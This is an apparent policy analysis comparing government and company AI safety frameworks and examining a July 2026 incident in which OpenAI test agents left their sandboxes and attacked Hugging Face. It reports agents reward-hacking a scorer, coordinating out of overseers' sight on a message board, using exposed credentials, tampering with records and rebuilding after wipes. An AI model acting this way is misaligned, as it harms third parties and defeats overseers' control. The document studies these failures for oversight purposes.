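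The Chinese government did not issue Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework, and Chinese companies don't have to follow it. Its approach is closer to OpenAI's or Google's than to TC260's list of permissions and approvals for agents. TC260 and the laboratory differ mainly in their roles, since a standards committee advises everyone who builds or uses agents, while a research laboratory can examine the model itself.

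Concordia AI also monitors how models from Chinese and foreign developers change over time. Its platform covers cyber attacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. For each area, it calculates a risk index from tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. The index rises with ability and falls with safety, so a model that refuses more dangerous requests can have a lower index even as its skills improve.

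In May 2026 the platform found that safety against loss of control had stagnated while safeguards against misuse had improved. A plausible explanation is that developers know how to train a model to refuse a request for a weapon, but no comparable request signals that an agent is getting out of control. The finding also depends on the chosen tests. Standard tests are good for comparing many models, but they may miss behaviour that appears only after hours of work with real tools, and a model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

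### When a company's promise becomes enforceable

Under California's SB 53, the state can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow the framework it has published. Company frameworks are therefore no longer entirely voluntary, although companies still choose the wording.

Companies can limit this legal exposure by keeping separate documents. Anthropic states that it meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, and OpenAI has its Frontier Governance Framework. The better-known voluntary policies can then contain ambitious goals that the company doesn't want a court to enforce. One advantage is that companies can set harder goals than they would if they risked a fine for each one they missed. But a reader who wants to know what a developer must do needs the compliance document as well as the voluntary policy.

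### Government and company approaches compared

The following table compares the main frameworks. The entries describe the published rules, which may differ from what companies do in practice.

| Framework | Object governed | Trigger | Main safeguard | Decision-maker | Evidence | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, TC260 version 3.0 | Models and deployed agents | Use, intelligence and scale | Separate identity, least privilege, human approval | The company, with possible spot checks by regulators | Company tests and outside verification | None of its own |
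| EU Code of Practice | Models, including with the tools they will use | Capability tiers | Safeguards for each tier, or no release | The provider, subject to challenge by the AI Office | Model Reports and outside evaluations | Fines under the AI Act |
| US practices of October 2026 | Agents in training or testing | An uninstructed action that compromises a control | Isolation, monitoring and automatic shutdown | The operator's senior leaders | Logs and outside audits | None |
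| California, SB 53 | The largest models, including internal use | Size of the model; certain incidents | A published framework and incident reports | The developer | Documents and reports to the state | Civil penalties |
| OpenAI | Models | High or Critical capability | Stronger security and limits on misuse | Leadership, after advice from an internal group | Internal tests and invited evaluators | None |
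| Anthropic | Models and how people use them | Capability or usage | A published argument about risk, and monitoring | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk Reports, sometimes with outside review | None |
| Google | Models, including high-risk internal use | Tracked or critical capability | Risk assessment, with a safety case at critical levels | An unnamed governance body | Early warning tests and monitoring after release | None |
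| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Models in their setting | Yellow and red lines | Controlled release, or suspension | The developer that adopts it | Tests of ability and behaviour | None |

The common summary that governments limit actions while companies limit capabilities has exceptions on both sides. It does fit the Chinese advice on agents, which restricts permissions and requires approvals, and OpenAI's thresholds for hacking and biology.

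Governments also classify AI systems by capability. The EU requires capability tiers for loss of control, the American executive order selects models by their cyber abilities, and TC260 considers a system's intelligence when it grades risk. Companies also restrict systems' actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes reviewing safety at each stage of development and withholding live internet access during frontier training. Google's possible safeguards include limiting a model's affordances, and Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on what people give a system access to.

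The summary also confuses a capability threshold with a capability limit. When a model reaches a threshold, the developer adds safeguards but usually doesn't make the model less capable. For example, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical because of what it could do, and much of the company's response was to restrict where Astra ran, which tools it had and who could use its hacking skills.

The differences between the documents depend more on who they address than on whether a government or a company wrote them. An office manager can cap the supplies agent's spending but can't retrain the model, so advice for her has to concern permissions. A developer can test and change the model before anyone uses it, and the EU's Code, which addresses developers, resembles their own frameworks. The October practices in the United States fit this explanation less well, because they concentrate on containment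 even though they mainly address organisations that train or test models.

Neither group pays much attention to goal drift. None of the three American companies has set a threshold based on a long-run test for drift.

### A proposal for real limits on capability

On 1 December 2026, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* reported a proposal by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, for shared safety standards that would limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. The industry could raise the limits as safety techniques improve and as people's own abilities develop. A company would have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient before its models went beyond each limit.

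Altman and Brockman argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. This goes further than the argument for execution limits, which assumes people can still choose sensible limits and recognise when a system has broken them. OpenAI proposes criteria for the first limit that focus on whether people can monitor a model, because it has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow.

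Shared standards would also address the collective action problem that led Anthropic to weaken its promise. If every developer had to stop at the same limit, a careful company would not fall behind for taking precautions. But OpenAI does not specify how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments might have. Without enforcement, a company that does not trust its competitors to stop would still have the same reason to continue.

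Measurement is another problem. OpenAI favours combining other evaluations with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next part of a text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one in two, perplexity falls to 2, so a lower figure is better. Perplexity is convenient because it is a single number and doesn't depend on whether the model cooperates in a task.

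OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make its agents considerably more capable while staying below a perplexity-based limit. OpenAI has published its own models' progress on this measure, but the figures come from internal code, and InfoCom reports that outsiders cannot verify them.

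## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, read against each framework

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, less than five months before the company's leaders proposed limits on capability. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) on 26 August. On the same day, two employees of METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and the chief scientist of the safety group Redwood Research published their own inquiry. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

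### What the agents were asked to do

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a weakness in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to use one particular weakness to obtain a "flag", a secret string that proves success, and was told that any other method would fail. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking so it could measure the models' full ability. Sandboxes were supposed to keep the agents away from the internet and one another.

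Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Agents that were stuck looked for help outside their sandboxes and began leaving messages for each other in a shared internal service. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some reached the public internet and found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed.

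About 700 of the 1,200 agents then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process its datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

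### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble since May.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or decided |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reached the internet | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden access |
| 27 June | Agents taking ExploitGym probed the research network | A security tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
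| 4–6 July | Heavy traffic from agents knocked out the shared service | OpenAI found that agents had administrator rights, then rebuilt the service |
| 7–8 July | Agents in new runs reached the internet again | OpenAI had let cyber tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alarm led OpenAI to evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face |

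On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The 27 June alarm seems the most important, because the staff who investigated it correctly worked out that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other systems, but no rule required a stop based on what they found. When OpenAI restarted its tests ten days later, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how significant the messages were.

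OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and blocked the test. By 23 July it had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind the attack and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another version from the family, one it had missed earlier.

### Was it goal drift?

At first the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's early statement that they acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own account of the intrusion said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

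Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were more interested in how the automated scorer worked. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They did not submit these flags because a paper about ExploitGym led them to expect a second check, in which a model would read their records and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. OpenAI was not using such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags for a perfect score. Instead, they attacked another company to look for clues about the check they expected.

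The investigators had a language model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

- 97 wanted the scorer's code, information about it or direct access to it.
- 89 wanted solutions or the records of other agents' attempts.
- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally.
- 25 were following another agent's assignment or a division of labour.
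- 21 wanted to help their peers.

Understanding the scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of them, and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, did most of their analysis, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

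OpenAI calls the behaviour reward hacking, which fits both motives, because an agent can cheat with stolen answers or by fooling the scorer. Evidence from training supports this explanation. One agent, asked to recreate a hidden program, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI also found that agents probed forbidden infrastructure more often as one of the research model's training runs went on. If reward hacking is the explanation, the agents began the test already inclined to pursue the score by any available route, and their goal did not shift in July.

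Some of the evidence looks more like goal drift. OpenAI writes that messages between agents caused some of them "to deviate from their goal", and that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. A few gave up their own task and volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail but might teach the others something. This is hard to explain as the pursuit of their own score, although several of these volunteers had already concluded that they couldn't pass.

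The speed of the change is evidence against goal drift. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part, and late arrivals joined very quickly, whereas the trading agents in Arike and colleagues' study drifted over long runs. The agents also still knew what they were allowed to do. One reasoned that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it." This awareness is not conclusive evidence against drift, because some of the models in Menon and colleagues' study also named the right goal while failing to act on it.

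A failure of containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face but not why they tried. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI itself concluded that alignment had failed as much as security. Reward hacking is the best explanation for most of the attack, and goal drift may describe the minority that abandoned their own tasks for the group. Four experiments could test this:

- OpenAI could give the same model only solvable tasks, or credit it for reporting that a task is impossible. If the agents stopped attacking, they had probably been pursuing the score.
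- It could show the message board to some agents at the start and to others after days of work. If only the second group joined in, that would suggest drift. The existing figures can't settle this, because an agent that works longer also has more time to find the board.
- It could compare versions of the model saved at different points in training, with runs of equal length. More attacks from later versions would point to training as the cause.
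- It could keep the sandbox closed and count attempts to leave it. A low count would suggest that the open route itself had tempted the agents.

The Decoder reports that METR wants independent inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedies address the root causes. The August investigation could examine neither question. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the model's training, and during their six days on site they could not query the research model. OpenAI has since restricted access to that model, so only OpenAI can decide whether anyone runs these experiments on it.

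### Which government provisions would have applied

The judgments here about whether each framework would have applied are inferences from its wording, not regulators' findings. Several of these documents were also published after July.

**China.** Clause 2.2.3(c) of TC260's version 3.0 closely fits the case. It describes an authorised agent that oversteps during a legitimate task and carries out an attack on its own. The clause doesn't exempt tests and would have applied from 8 July at the latest, but the framework is voluntary and appeared two months later. China's emergency response guide of September 2025, which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) discusses, applies to generative AI services, so it probably doesn't cover a developer's internal test.

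**Singapore's** framework for agentic AI lists four triggers for human approval, according to the *Singapore Consensus*. Two of them, outlier behaviour and high-stakes decisions, would have applied when an agent first used somebody else's credentials. But the triggers probably don't cover internal tests, because they seem to be written for agents acting on a user's behalf.

**European Union.** The Code of Practice requires a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI found evidence that its agents were involved, the report was due by 25 July. Whether the AI Act applies to tests is disputed, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never meant to sell. The Commission would have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, although few agents ran on it.

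**United States.** The October practices are the only government document here written specifically for training and testing. By their definition, a control incident had occurred by 26 May, when agents got around the block on internet access. The automatic shutdown they recommend would have ended the run that on-call staff allowed to continue on 27 June. However, the practices are voluntary and came three months after the intrusion. The June executive order would have added little, because it concerns testing before release. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a Senate bill from September 2025 also defines loss of control broadly, including operating beyond the intended scope and subverting oversight.

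**California and New York.** SB 53 covers models used inside a company, but the intrusion did not have to be reported as loss of control because it injured nobody. The provision on deceptive techniques fits better, since some agents tampered with their own records. The exception for tests of deception may not apply because ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking. The state would still have to show that the tampering materially increased catastrophic risk. New York's law was not yet in force, though the definition its legislature first passed would probably have covered the intrusion.

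**United Kingdom.** No British provision would have applied, because the AI Security Institute has no power over a developer's own tests.

### Which company provisions would have applied

This case exposes a weakness that company frameworks share. They use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so testing often happens before those safeguards are required.

**OpenAI.** Under the Preparedness Framework, only a Critical rating requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI did not give any model that rating until September. The research model may have warranted it earlier, since OpenAI writes that its agents discovered unknown vulnerabilities and attacked hardened production systems. If so, the safeguards should have been in place before the July tests, but OpenAI would have relied on tests like these to learn that the model needed them.

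**Anthropic.** The misalignment threshold probably wouldn't have applied, because only a few OpenAI employees used the research model and the company didn't rely on it heavily. The duty to analyse a riskier model used only internally comes closer to applying. If the deadline were counted from 20 July, the analysis would have been due by 19 August.

**Google's** stealth level covers high-risk internal use, so the first breakout in May could have prompted an assessment. Testing and training could have continued in the meantime.

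**Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI.** Their framework would have required them to suspend development or deployment of a model in the red zone, as OpenAI partly did on 25 July. It covers development, but its thresholds also depend on what earlier tests have shown.

### Whether the pattern holds elsewhere

The problem occurred in several models. On 19 July, agents running on a separate OpenAI model with different final training found material that earlier agents had left and used it to regain administrator access. Anthropic's agents and Kimi K3 also got beyond their tests that summer. These cases support the October practices' assumption that capable agents will often find gaps in their containment. They are weaker evidence about motive, because no inquiry into another developer's agents has been as detailed as the one by Wijk and colleagues.

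OpenAI's preliminary results suggest that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall to less than a hundredth of its earlier level when ExploitGym was repeated with the system prompt and software that OpenAI's customers use. If these results hold up, an office manager's supplies agent is much less likely to behave this way than the same model in a laboratory, where companies deliberately remove protections.

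### What many agents add

Most execution limits are designed for one agent at a time. If an office gives forty agents a card each with a €400 limit, together they can spend €16,000 without any of them exceeding their limit. The agents in ExploitGym also had separate sandboxes and budgets, but they pooled their discoveries and achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think one agent could not have managed alone, even if it ran for a very long time.

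The group's projects also outlasted its members. When the agent that started the main message board was running low on budget, it handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the newcomer. Stopping one agent, or even erasing the messages, therefore achieves little. OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July, and agents had built another by the evening of 8 July.

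Working in a group made it easier for agents to set aside their doubts. Many recognised that the attack was wrong or out of scope, but the investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a person, and none actually did. Some agents treated the message board as the authority to consult, which occasionally restrained them. One agent asked for consent to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and no email was sent.

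The agents' coordination was far from perfect. They accidentally impersonated each other, spread false theories about why their containers had reset and crashed their own runs. The investigators also warn that their analysis software may have made the group seem more impressive than it was. Even so, a monitor that compares each agent's actions only with that agent's goal would miss part of what happened, because sharing a file or answering a question looks harmless until somebody sees what the group is building. OpenAI now plans to treat unauthorised coordination between agents as a reason to escalate.

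### Responding after the limits have failed

A year before the intrusion, Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the policy institute RAND found that companies had no consistent approach to escalating risks and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). OpenAI's on-call staff later ran into this gap. The researchers also warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it.

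They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Developers should write escalation protocols, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments should consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that participants also prioritised escalation thresholds agreed in advance and channels for coordinating the response. A direct channel between security teams might have saved OpenAI and Hugging Face several days of investigating the same intrusion separately.

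OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alarm is false. On 27 June the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule makes pausing the default when staff are unsure, but it depends on false alarms being rare. If a monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of 20,000 agents, staff would face 20 such decisions in one round of tests, and researchers would soon want the rule relaxed.

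OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI had improved its detection of exactly this behaviour with hindsight, and the outside investigators didn't assess its safeguards.

For the most serious cases, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends containing and neutralising the threat if recovery would be extremely costly, and resilience measures if recovery would be impossible. The July intrusion was less serious than either, because revoking credentials locked the agents out of Hugging Face and OpenAI could still shut its models down.

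The Institute for Security and Technology published a scale of warning levels in February 2026 that uses seven indicators, including deception, unauthorised acquisition of resources, and behavioural drift. The institute takes no position on the current level of risk, so the last column is an inference.

| Level | Main description | Does the intrusion fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation without any indicators | No |
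| 1 | Indicators appear only in research or controlled tests | The agents were in a test, but their victim was not |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in production, or several research findings that agree | Yes, if an attack on a production system counts |
| 3 | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern, or two indicators in one system | Partly: agents acquired resources and used deception |
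| 4 | Widespread production incidents with concealment and measurable harm, or systems that operate outside their bounds and actively undermine safety mechanisms | The second description fits closely |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and harm at scale | No, because corrective measures worked |

Level 4's wording fits the intrusion most closely, although a strict reader could choose level 1 because the agents were never in commercial use. The scale separates research from production and has no obvious level for a research agent that attacks someone else's production system.

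On Apollo Research's damage-based scale, the same event would count only as a deviation unless it caused very great damage. The institute's levels depend largely on behaviour, which makes them more useful to someone deciding whether to stop a run. On 27 June nobody could have estimated the damage, but the agents were already outside their limits.
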